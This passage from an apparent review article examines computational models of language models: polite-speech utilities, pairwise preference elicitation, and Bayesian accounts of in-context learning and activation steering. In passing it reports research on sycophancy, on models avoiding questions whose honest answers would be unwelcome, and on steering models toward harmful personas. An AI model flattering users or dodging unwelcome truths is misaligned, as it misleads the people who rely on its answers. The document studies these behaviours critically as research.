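Next comes a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who knows that speakers can be kind and works out both the rating and the speaker's balance from what was said: $P_{L_1}(s,\phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s,\phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$. The second-order speaker, $S_2$, talks to this shrewder listener and so has a third goal, which is to make a particular impression. The total utility is

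$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{pre}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u)$$

and the speaker chooses $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U_{\text{total}}}$. The three weights $\omega$ show how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, pleasing the listener and managing the impression. At this level $\phi$ is the balance that the speaker wants to be seen as having, which may differ from the balance the speaker actually strikes.

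A researcher fitting this model is in much the same position as the pragmatic listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that a listener who knows the true state and hears the utterance can infer the speaker's likely goals.

### A one-star cake

Suppose a cake deserves one star. To keep the numbers small, assume there are only two ratings (one star and three stars), two comments ("terrible" and "not amazing"), and two kinds of first-order speaker (purely informative and purely kind). All of these start out equally likely, and $\alpha$ is 2. "Not amazing" is equally true of both ratings, while "terrible" is nine times as likely to be true of a one-star cake as of a three-star cake.

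The literal listener therefore gives one star a probability of 0.9 after "terrible" and 0.5 after "not amazing". A purely informative speaker describing a one-star cake weights the two phrases by $0.9^2$ and $0.5^2$, so it says "terrible" 76% of the time, compared with 4% for a three-star cake. A purely kind speaker compares the listener's expected ratings, 1.2 stars after "terrible" and 2.0 after "not amazing", and says "terrible" 17% of the time whatever the cake is like.

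The pragmatic listener uses these figures to infer the speaker's goals. "Terrible" mostly comes from informative speakers, so hearing it raises the probability of an informative speaker to 0.70, while hearing "not amazing" lowers it to 0.42. The second-order speaker takes these inferences into account. The table uses weights of 0.4 for informing, 0.1 for pleasing and 0.5 for the impression the speaker makes, which are close to those Yoon and colleagues estimated for people asked to be both informative and kind.

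| | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic listener's probability of one star | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Informational utility | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| Social utility (expected stars) | 1.36 | 2.25 |
| Presentational utility, to seem informative | −0.35 | −0.87 |
| Presentational utility, to seem kind | −1.22 | −0.54 |
| Choice of a speaker who wants to seem informative | 73% | 27% |
| Choice of a speaker who wants to seem kind | 44% | 56% |

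The two speakers in the last rows have identical weights and differ only in the impression they want to make.

With the full set of comments, the model also explains why people hedge. Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people to choose comments on work of varying quality. When told to be both honest and kind about bad work, people favoured phrases such as "it wasn't terrible". Of seven versions of the model, each with a different subset of the three goals, only the one with all three reproduced this preference. That version also explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best one, after allowing for its extra flexibility.

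### Six chatbots and eight comments

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same stories, with ratings from one to five stars. In each story, someone asks an expert's opinion of a cake, a poem or a similar creation, and the prompt states how many stars the expert thinks it deserves. The model then picks one of eight comments: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. The options appear in a shuffled order each time.

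In three framings, the network had to predict what a character would say, advise a user on what to say, or answer as the expert itself. The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no extended reasoning and with low and medium reasoning budgets. Some prompts also told the network to be informative, to make the person feel good, or to do both. In a separate task, each network answered yes or no to questions such as whether someone who gave the cake two stars thought it was "not bad". The researchers took the literal meanings from these answers rather than assuming that the networks understand the words exactly as people do.

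Networks with reasoning projected more informativeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\phi$ was 0.228 higher with a low reasoning budget than without reasoning, and 0.211 higher with a medium budget. Reasoning may not be the cause, however, because the networks without it were different, older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o instead of o4-mini. Only the comparison between low and medium budgets keeps the model the same, and that difference was not significant.

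The instructions about goals moved the networks' fitted parameters in the expected directions, and by more than they move people's. People had a $\phi$ of 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind. The networks' $\phi$ rose sharply under the first instruction and dropped sharply under the second. People asked to be kind apparently still try to be somewhat honest, while the networks followed the instruction more literally.

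Murthy and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, would appear in the utility model as a low $\phi$ and a high presentational weight, with low weights on informing and pleasing. All three language model families showed this pattern when told to make the person feel good, and it became much stronger from no reasoning to a low reasoning budget. Because the prompt asked for flattery, the result does not show that the networks flatter people unasked. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing the pattern on language models trained to be sycophantic.

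The low weight on pleasing is odd, since these networks had just been told to please. In the model, a network's choice of warm words can reflect a weight on the listener's feelings or a weight on seeming kind. These are hard to separate because, as the table above shows, both favour "not amazing" over "terrible" and differ only in how strongly they favour each of the other comments. The claim that a network's weight is on seeming kind rather than on the listener's feelings therefore depends on fine details of the fit. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the model's complexity may make it difficult to estimate the important parameters reliably.

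### Following the weights through training

With open-weight models, the researchers could track how the polite-speech model's fitted weights changed during training. They started from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave each preference training, which adjusts a network towards replies that people or another model rated higher. The ratings came from either UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements that emphasise harmlessness. The researchers trained each model on each dataset with two algorithms, DPO and PPO, for a total of eight configurations, and fitted the polite-speech model at regular points in each run.

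Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and a lower social weight than training on HH-RLHF, as their contents would suggest. This is some of the best evidence that the weights measure something real, because the fitting procedure used no information about which ratings a network had trained on.

The starting model mattered more than the ratings or the algorithm. Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama under every combination of the two. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have an outsized influence. But both starting models were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the lasting difference could come from that stage. The researchers' own preference training was also short, at one pass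 through the data.

### How good is the fit?

Murthy and colleagues checked their fits to the commercial models on held-out data. The mean squared error was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with random ones, a highly significant difference.

Random parameters are a weak baseline. The random version used the same equations and literal meanings, so the comparison fairly isolates the contribution of the fitted weights. But its weights came from broad distributions that did not depend on the network's choices, and almost any parameters estimated from those choices should beat them. If the error is an average over the eight comments, 0.03 means that the model typically misses a comment's probability by about 17 percentage points, compared with 24 for random parameters. An error of 17 points is large when the average probability is 12.5%. Better baselines would include how often the network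 uses each comment overall, a rule that matches the comment to the rating, or parameters fitted to a different network.

Comparing the model with versions that have fewer goals would also be useful, because a fitted weight depends on which other goals the model includes. For people asked to be both informative and kind, Yoon and colleagues estimated an informational weight of 0.36 in the full model, 0.54 without the presentational goal and 0.64 without the social goal. The full model did best in the comparison on human data. Murthy and colleagues applied it to language models, and they note that other goals might describe language models better.

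### Utilities from pairwise choices

Another method does not require a list of goals in advance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two states of the world they preferred, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The study covered 500 outcomes and 23 models, and repeated each question ten times in each order so that a bias toward answering "A" would cancel out.

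The fitted model gives each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $v$. To compare outcomes 1 and 2, it takes the gap between their means, $d = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, and the combined spread, $s = \sqrt{v_1 + v_2}$. The network then prefers outcome 1 with probability

$$p = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot's mean is one unit higher and both variances are 1, the network should choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

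A single set of utilities can fit well only if the choices are consistent. It could not match the choices of a network that preferred the parrot to a mug, the mug to a kayak and the kayak to the parrot. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed such cycles. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preference in 92.0% of held-out pairs, while the same procedure scored 50.3% on a random chooser. More capable models were more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have already emerged in AI.

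The most quoted result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

They then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life appeared to have the same utility as about ten American lives.

Such ratios are sensitive to $a$, which measures how much the network responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A gap of 0.46 between the two values of $b$ gives a rate of 1.6 to 1 when $a$ is 1, but 10 to 1 when $a$ is 0.2. A network that slightly favours one country's name and responds little to the number of lives will therefore seem to value lives very unequally.

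### What happens when the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking of countries came from forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose that option in 100% of comparisons. On a four-point scale without a middle option, a ranking reappeared. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format.

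Their experiment covers one model and averages ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so it doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure. It also doesn't rule out a preference, because a truly indifferent network should split its forced choices evenly, and GPT-4o did not. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny any preference when asked outright. Developers have good reason to train a chatbot to call all lives equal, and the network could still favor some lives only when it has to choose. But a tendency that disappears whenever there is a neutral option is a weak basis for predicting how the network would make real decisions, which usually offer more than two choices.

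Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether networks work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first replicated the original result with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models translate Chinese texts and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the promise compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with entries written for a low-ranked one.

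Entries written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models had room to improve, because urging them to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28. But the models did worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries beat ones written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. This could mean that the models cared about the harm, or that training against harmful requests also weakens work connected with them.

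Other experiments found preferences that do affect what models do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models begin whichever task they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one about 14% of the time. The cake study could not detect this form of politeness because its networks had to say something.

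Wang and colleagues also found, as *Utility Engineering* had, that more capable models have more consistent preferences. Part of that trend may come from weaker models' habit of favouring whichever option is listed first, or whichever is listed second. For tasks drawn from real occupations, the link between capability and consistency was no longer significant once they excluded the models with the strongest position bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models persisted for different lengths of time at a task that earned a donation, depending on who would receive it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferred outcomes never motivate them.

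### Does a fitted utility show that a network has a value?

Economists often define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition and leave aside whether models feel anything. By that standard, the case that models have values is strong. The fitted utilities predict choices that were not used to fit them. Larger models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Training on different ratings changes the polite-speech weights in sensible directions. Researchers rarely require more evidence than this before attributing a preference to a person, and it would be arbitrary to require evidence of an inner mechanism only for machines.

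One objection to treating fitted utilities as values is that a model can rank things consistently without valuing them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies pairwise comparison to jokes and moral dilemmas, but also to the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. A network that has learned city populations will rank cities consistently, and the same fitting procedure will give each city a "utility", but this doesn't mean the network values Chicago more than Boston. A consistent ranking of outcomes could likewise come from learning what people usually consider good. The study also finds that several orderings predict the choices better than one, which counts against a single scale of value.

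*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a network answers with a single token, its choice rule is exactly a standard economic model of choice, with the network's raw scores for the options as their utilities. Utilities therefore exist for any single question, however the network arrives at its scores. Only experiments can show whether an option keeps the same utility when the alternatives, the order or the labels change. The study distinguishes consistency about economic content from indifference to such irrelevant features.

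A summary of choices only has to hold for the kind of question used to elicit them, while a value should also affect what the network does when the question changes. By this test, some preferences look more like values than others. GPT-4o's ranking of countries did not hold when a neutral option was added, and high-ranked outcomes did not improve any model's essays. There is better evidence that avoiding unwelcome truths is a value, since this preference appeared in all 20 models and determined which questions they went on to answer.

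Researchers could also test the polite-speech model in a way that is not possible with pairwise utilities. In Jarecki and colleagues' terms, pairwise utilities are a measurement model, because they come entirely from the choices they explain. The polite-speech model also contains a listener whose beliefs follow from the words and the rating scale. Researchers could ask the network how many stars someone would infer from "not amazing", and whether the speaker was being kind. If the network's answers differed from the inferences of the model's pragmatic listener, the fitted weights would still summarise the network's comments, but it would be doubtful that the network chooses them by anticipating such a listener.

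## Bayesian models of how transformers learn from context

The learning rules and utility models that researchers fitted to chatbots came from research on people. Rational analysis, the method behind "Embers of Autoregression", instead starts from the problem a network is trained to solve. Researchers who generate the training data themselves can extend this analysis by calculating the exact probability that an ideal predictor would give to every possible next token and comparing it with the network's.

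Suppose each training sequence comes from its own hidden source, such as a coin whose bias changes from one sequence to the next. Training penalises a network by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible average loss. It starts with the correct prior over sources, updates it after every token, and averages the sources' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

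In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token pretraining is enough to explain in-context learning on familiar kinds of data. For several simple sources, they calculated how quickly an ideal predictor's uncertainty falls with each token. The loss of small transformers converged to these curves during training. If every sequence comes from the same biased coin, the curve is flat, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. If the source never produces two 1s in a row, the curve drops after one token and then stays level.

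### Two ways to predict the next ball

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to model how transformers change during training. In the simplest of its three tasks, the researchers make $D$ urns for training, each containing balls of $m$ types in proportions chosen uniformly at random. Every training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one urn with replacement, and the transformer predicts each ball from the ones before it.

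The ideal predictor depends on what one assumes about the urns. A memorising predictor, $M$, assumes that the $D$ training urns are the only ones that exist. If $w_d^{(k)}$ is the share of type $k$ in urn $d$, and the sequence $s$ so far contains $n_j$ balls of type $j$, then

$$M(k \mid s) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(d \mid s)\, w_d^{(k)}, \qquad p(d \mid s) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{m} \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}$$

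A generalising predictor, $G$, assumes that the urn could have any proportions. After $C$ balls its prediction is

$$G(k \mid s) = \frac{n_k + 1}{C + m}$$

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, the rest blue. After a single red ball, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.68 and the generalising predictor gives 0.67. After 12 red and 8 blue balls, the memorising predictor's odds are 256 to 1 for the 80% urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalising predictor gives 13/22, or 0.59. If the balls came from a new urn with 60% red, the generalising predictor would be almost exactly right, while the memorising predictor would overestimate red by 0.20 because it puts nearly all its probability on the wrong urn.

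The other two tasks also have a memorising and a generalising predictor. In linear regression, the network is given lists of numbers, each with a noisy weighted sum of its entries, and predicts the sum for the next list. The memorising predictor uses only the sets of weights from training, while the generalising one estimates the weights from the prompt by ridge regression. In classification, the network labels an item that resembles one in the prompt. The memorising predictor ignores the prompt and recalls labels from training, while the generalising one copies the labels of similar items in the prompt.

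Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks (urns, sets of weights or labelled items) and located each network between the two predictors at many points in training. If $h$ stands for the network's predictions and $d$ for the distance between two sets of predictions, its position is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

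which is 0 for a network that matches $G$ and 1 for one that matches $M$. With few tasks, the networks soon behaved like the memorising predictor. With many, they behaved like the generalising one, often for the whole of training. In between, they generalised at first and later switched to memorising, so they became worse at new tasks as training continued. Other researchers had already reported both effects, but mostly in separate tasks and with separate explanations.

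### Weighing loss against complexity

Memorising almost always gives a lower loss on the training data, so it is puzzling that a network would generalise at all, and also that it would stop after it had started. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both by modelling training as a second layer of Bayesian inference, in which the hypotheses are the two predictors themselves. The log of the posterior odds is the sum of two parts:

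$$\eta = \ln \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M)}{P(\text{data} \mid G)} + \ln \frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The first part measures how much better the memorising predictor explains the training data. If its average loss is lower by $\Delta L$, an ideal learner would gain $\Delta L$ of evidence from each of $N$ training steps, or $N\,\Delta L$ in all. Real networks learn more slowly. The gap between their loss and its limit typically shrinks as $A/N^{\alpha}$, and the sum of this gap over $N$ steps is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace $N$ with an effective number of steps, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

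The second part is a prior that favours simple predictors. Its basis is Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor, and the prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. No one can compute $K$ exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with four standard compression programs and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to store a table of every training urn, so its complexity grows with $D$, while the generalising predictor needs only a short formula. Combining the two parts gives

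$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

The model predicts that the network will mix the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on $M$ and the rest on $G$.

In an example with invented numbers, the generalising predictor compresses to 4,096 bits and the memorising one to 32,768. If $\beta$ is 1/3, these become 16 and 32, so the prior favours generalising by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000 to 1, and memorising has a penalty of 11.1 in log-odds. The example also sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, $\gamma$ to 1 and $\Delta L$ to 0.1. The last column gives the network's predicted probability of red for a prompt where $M$ gives 0.80 and $G$ gives 0.59.

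| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Log-odds $\eta$ | Weight on $M$ | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −6.1 | 0.002 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 10 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 22,500 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 8.9 | 0.9999 | 0.80 |

The transformer switches to the memorising predictor when the evidence equals the penalty, after about 12,300 steps. Making that predictor eight times as large would triple the penalty and delay the switch to about 111,000 steps. Adding urns also makes the two predictors more alike, which reduces $\Delta L$ and delays the switch further. With enough urns, the switch might not happen in any practical amount of training.

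### How well the model predicts the networks

The free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues drew 72 maps of behaviour, each for one type of task and one choice of settings such as network width and prompt length. Each map follows 11 training runs, with different numbers of tasks, over the course of training. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the points on a map and kept the rest for testing. The predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. An earlier method, which fits a separate weight at every point, would need over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

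The fit is impressive, but the three parameters contribute less to it than the scores suggest. Across much of each map, the network is close to one of the two predictors, neither of which has any fitted parameters. The three parameters mainly set where the boundary between the predictors lies and how gradual it is. All three seem necessary for that, because removing any of them made the fit visibly worse.

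Wurgaft and colleagues also derived new predictions from the formula. An earlier study of regression had concluded that a network trained on enough tasks only moves closer to the generalising predictor. The formula implies that even such a network drifts slowly towards memorising, and the networks did, approaching both predictors but the memorising one faster. The formula also implies that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary, as the networks' behaviour did. However, the researchers measured this on S-shaped curves they had fitted to the data, and any such curve changes fastest around its middle.

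The most demanding prediction was that the time before a network switches to memorising would grow faster than the number of urns. Testing it took up to 10 million training steps, compared with 100,000 in the main experiments. The switch times did grow faster than the number of urns, though the last two switches came later than predicted.

The formula also implies that the weight on memorising should eventually approach one, but in networks trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment), it often levelled off before then. Gradually lowering the rate brought some networks closer to the predicted curve. In regression, this worked when the rate had first risen over 500 steps, but not when it had risen over 5,000.

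### What the researchers supplied in advance

The model makes its predictions without the network's weights, but it needs a lot of other information. The researchers could write down both ideal predictors exactly because they created the training distribution. No one can write down exact ideal predictors for the text used to train a commercial language model.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose the two predictors themselves. Very early in training, a network matches neither predictor, so they applied the model only after a mixture of the two could describe the network well. Park and colleagues had found four predictors in a related task. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their model to extend to that task but have not tried it. They fitted the model to sequences from the training tasks, where memorising works well, and left new tasks for later work.

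The complexity measure needed a correction in three classification settings. The two predictors compressed to about the same size, but the networks clearly tended to memorise when there were few items. The researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's size by five, which restored a good fit. They acknowledge that a compressed Python program is at best a rough guide to what is difficult for a transformer.

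Wurgaft and colleagues also use "rational" in a special sense, to mean the best a learner can do within a constraint on the network. Under this constraint, the learner in the example above counts 10,000 steps of data as 100, ignoring most of its evidence. Assuming a constraint is legitimate, but they chose this one because networks were already known to learn this way. The good fit is therefore better evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity than for the networks being optimal.

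### Beliefs and unfamiliar sequences

Different beliefs can also produce similar predictions. Someone who is sure a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish such cases by having the network generate many long continuations of the sequence. About half the tosses in each continuation should be heads under the first belief, and all or none under the second. The distribution of these proportions across continuations is an estimate of the network's posterior.

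They first tested this on a transformer trained on coins of every bias. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the proportions closely followed the correct posterior. They then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains, which are sequences where each token depends only on the previous one. Transformers again shifted from memorising to generalising when trained on more tasks, and again generalised temporarily during training, so neither effect was an artifact of comparing only predictions.

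In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested how transformers behave outside their training conditions. In one experiment, each token stood for a pair of symbols, and each symbol followed its own Markov chain. After training, they shuffled the token labels. A Bayesian predictor that still uses the old labels cannot fully adapt, however long the sequence, and they calculated that it would keep losing 2.237 bits per token compared with a predictor given the true source. The transformer's loss was 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens. In another test, they replaced the chains partway through a sequence. Replacing both should increase the loss by twice as much as replacing one, or 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits.

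These predictions came from the training distribution alone, with no parameters fitted to the transformer's behaviour. It is also harder to attribute their accuracy to flexible curve-fitting, because the transformer made the same mistakes as a Bayesian predictor with outdated assumptions.

How closely a transformer matches the ideal Bayesian predictor depends on its size and amount of training. When the pairing of symbols changed from sequence to sequence, the network had to infer it from the prompt. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token in two runs, slightly more than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038. The ideal predictor would therefore have been a poor model of the smaller networks.

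### Coin flips and sudden changes in GPT-3.5

For a pretrained language model, researchers have to guess the hypotheses. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did this for sequences of coin flips in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. They introduced the term "cognitive interpretability" for explaining a language model's behaviour through the hypotheses and algorithms that might produce it, and saw this approach as a middle ground between benchmark scores and the study of circuits.

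Researchers showed GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. For each of nine patterns, the model assigned a high probability to a random process when the sequence was short, then switched quite suddenly to a non-random algorithm as the sequence grew. The length at which it switched differed between patterns. It did not switch on truly random sequences, so length alone does not explain the change. The switch was less clear for longer patterns, and most earlier GPT models did not switch at all.

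Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 continues repetitive text regardless of the question it was asked. Bigelow and colleagues tested this by adding long runs of alternating heads and tails after multiple-choice exam questions. In most cases, the model still assigned a high probability to answering the question.

They took the sudden changes as a sign that the model selects a single hypothesis instead of averaging over several. Suppose the hypotheses are a fair coin and a fixed pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. An averaging predictor weights both hypotheses by their posterior probabilities, so its prediction changes gradually. A selecting predictor uses only the more probable hypothesis, so its prediction changes abruptly when the other becomes more probable. The table shows the probability that each predictor assigns to the next flip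 in the pattern.

| Flips seen | Averaging, prior 1 in 4 | Selecting, prior 1 in 4 | Averaging, prior 1 in a million | Selecting, prior 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Averaging and selection are easy to tell apart when the prior is 1 in 4, as in Bigelow and colleagues' example. But if the pattern starts out very improbable, averaging also produces a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise. A sudden change is therefore weak evidence for selection unless the prior is known, and no one knows it for GPT-3.5. How many flips the change takes is more informative. In this example, an averaging predictor takes about ten flips to raise the pattern's probability from 3% to 97%, while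 a selecting predictor takes one.

GPT-3.5's changes were fast but not instantaneous, so Bigelow and colleagues also described a "soft" selection that raises each posterior to a power $\tau$ before averaging. With two hypotheses, this multiplies the log-odds by $\tau$. An averaging predictor with a different prior and more weight on each flip would make the same predictions. The curves therefore can't distinguish soft selection from averaging unless something else fixes how much each flip should count.

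The study also modelled how GPT-3.5 generates coin flips. Like people, GPT-3.5 avoided long runs of heads or tails. A simple rule partly reproduced this behaviour by favouring whichever side had come up less often in the last five flips. If four of the five were tails, for example, the rule gives tails a probability of 0.2 for a fair coin. The rule did not explain why GPT-3.5 repeated some much longer sequences more often than expected.

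### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) get similarly sudden changes from a Bayesian model with no selection step. They combine prompting with activation steering, an internal intervention that adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's activity at one layer. Researchers make the vector by averaging the network's activity over examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that show the opposite.

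The experiments asked language models whether they would say statements such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what they want. The prompt first listed up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a certain persona. There were five such personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model of behaviour gives the log-odds that the network will answer in line with the persona:

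$$\ln \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is its absence, $x$ is the prompt, $b$ is the prior log-odds, and $m$ is the steering strength. The $N$ examples supply the evidence. Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change of prior.

For example, suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the network needs 36 examples before it has a 50% chance of answering like the persona. Steering towards the persona with a strength of 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and steering away from it equally strongly raises it to 64. Near these crossovers, a small change in the prompt or the steering can change behaviour greatly, which is a safety concern when the persona is harmful.

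Across the five personas, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. For the number of examples at the crossover, the correlation was 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models and for Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also worked for a task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, with a correlation of 0.96.

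The formula has limits, though. When steering was too strong, the answers went to 50% whatever the prompt contained, and steering had no clear effect on at least one model. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses.

A logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples has the same equation as the Bayesian model. The high correlations show that the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds, which is useful for predicting when behaviour will change. They provide less support for interpreting steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence, because the equation would be the same if steering supplied a fixed amount of evidence. The persona experiments also used only examples that supported the same persona. A prompt with 40 answers for a persona and 40 against it would be a better test, because under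 the model's assumptions the answers should cancel out and leave only the prior.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A rival account describes in-context learning as running an algorithm on the prompt, such as least squares or gradient descent. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the Bayesian account to describe what pretraining aims at and the algorithmic one to describe how a network might achieve it. The two accounts can make identical predictions. For example, ridge regression is an algorithm, but it also gives the Bayesian average when the prior on the weights is a normal distribution. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang (2026) constructed tasks on which the predictions differ. The noise at one moment in these tasks is related to the noise at the next, and the Bayesian predictor can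 use this relation to do better than any method that only minimises error on the examples. Zhang's main results are for state-space models, a different type of network from transformers.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the Bayesian account of language models. Its test applies to data whose order does not matter, such as patients' results in a drug trial. Suppose a Bayesian predictor predicts the next patient's result, then generates results for several more patients from its own predictions and predicts again. The second prediction should on average equal the first, because the generated results contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

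The generalising urn predictor has this property. After two red balls and one blue, it gives red a probability of 3/5. Adding an imagined red ball raises this to 4/6, and adding an imagined blue one instead lowers it to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. A predictor that reacts too strongly to the latest red ball, moving to 0.8 instead of 4/6, would average 0.68, so its predictions would keep drifting towards red without any new information.

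Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. The property held over short stretches, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as it should in Bayesian learning. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The drift shows that the models did not treat the data as unordered. But a Bayesian who thought the source might change over time would also give more weight to recent results, and for most text would be right to. A language model has little reason to assume that order is irrelevant just because the experimenters know it is. The reason for the drift makes no difference to a hospital filling in missing patients, because the predictions would be unreliable either way. It matters for the method of Aswadi and colleagues, which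 infers a network's beliefs from its own continuations and so works only if these do not drift.

Wurgaft and colleagues say that researchers should ask which assumptions would make a network's behaviour Bayesian. Earlier researchers had called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training tasks, yet it is optimal for the wider distribution that those tasks came from. This is a fair point, but it makes the label "Bayesian" very flexible, because researchers can find a suitable prior for many behaviours after seeing them. The Bayesian account is easiest to test when researchers fix the sources and the prior before they look at the network's behaviour, as Feder and Urbanke did, but no one can yet do this for a language model trained on the internet.

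## Process models found by automated search

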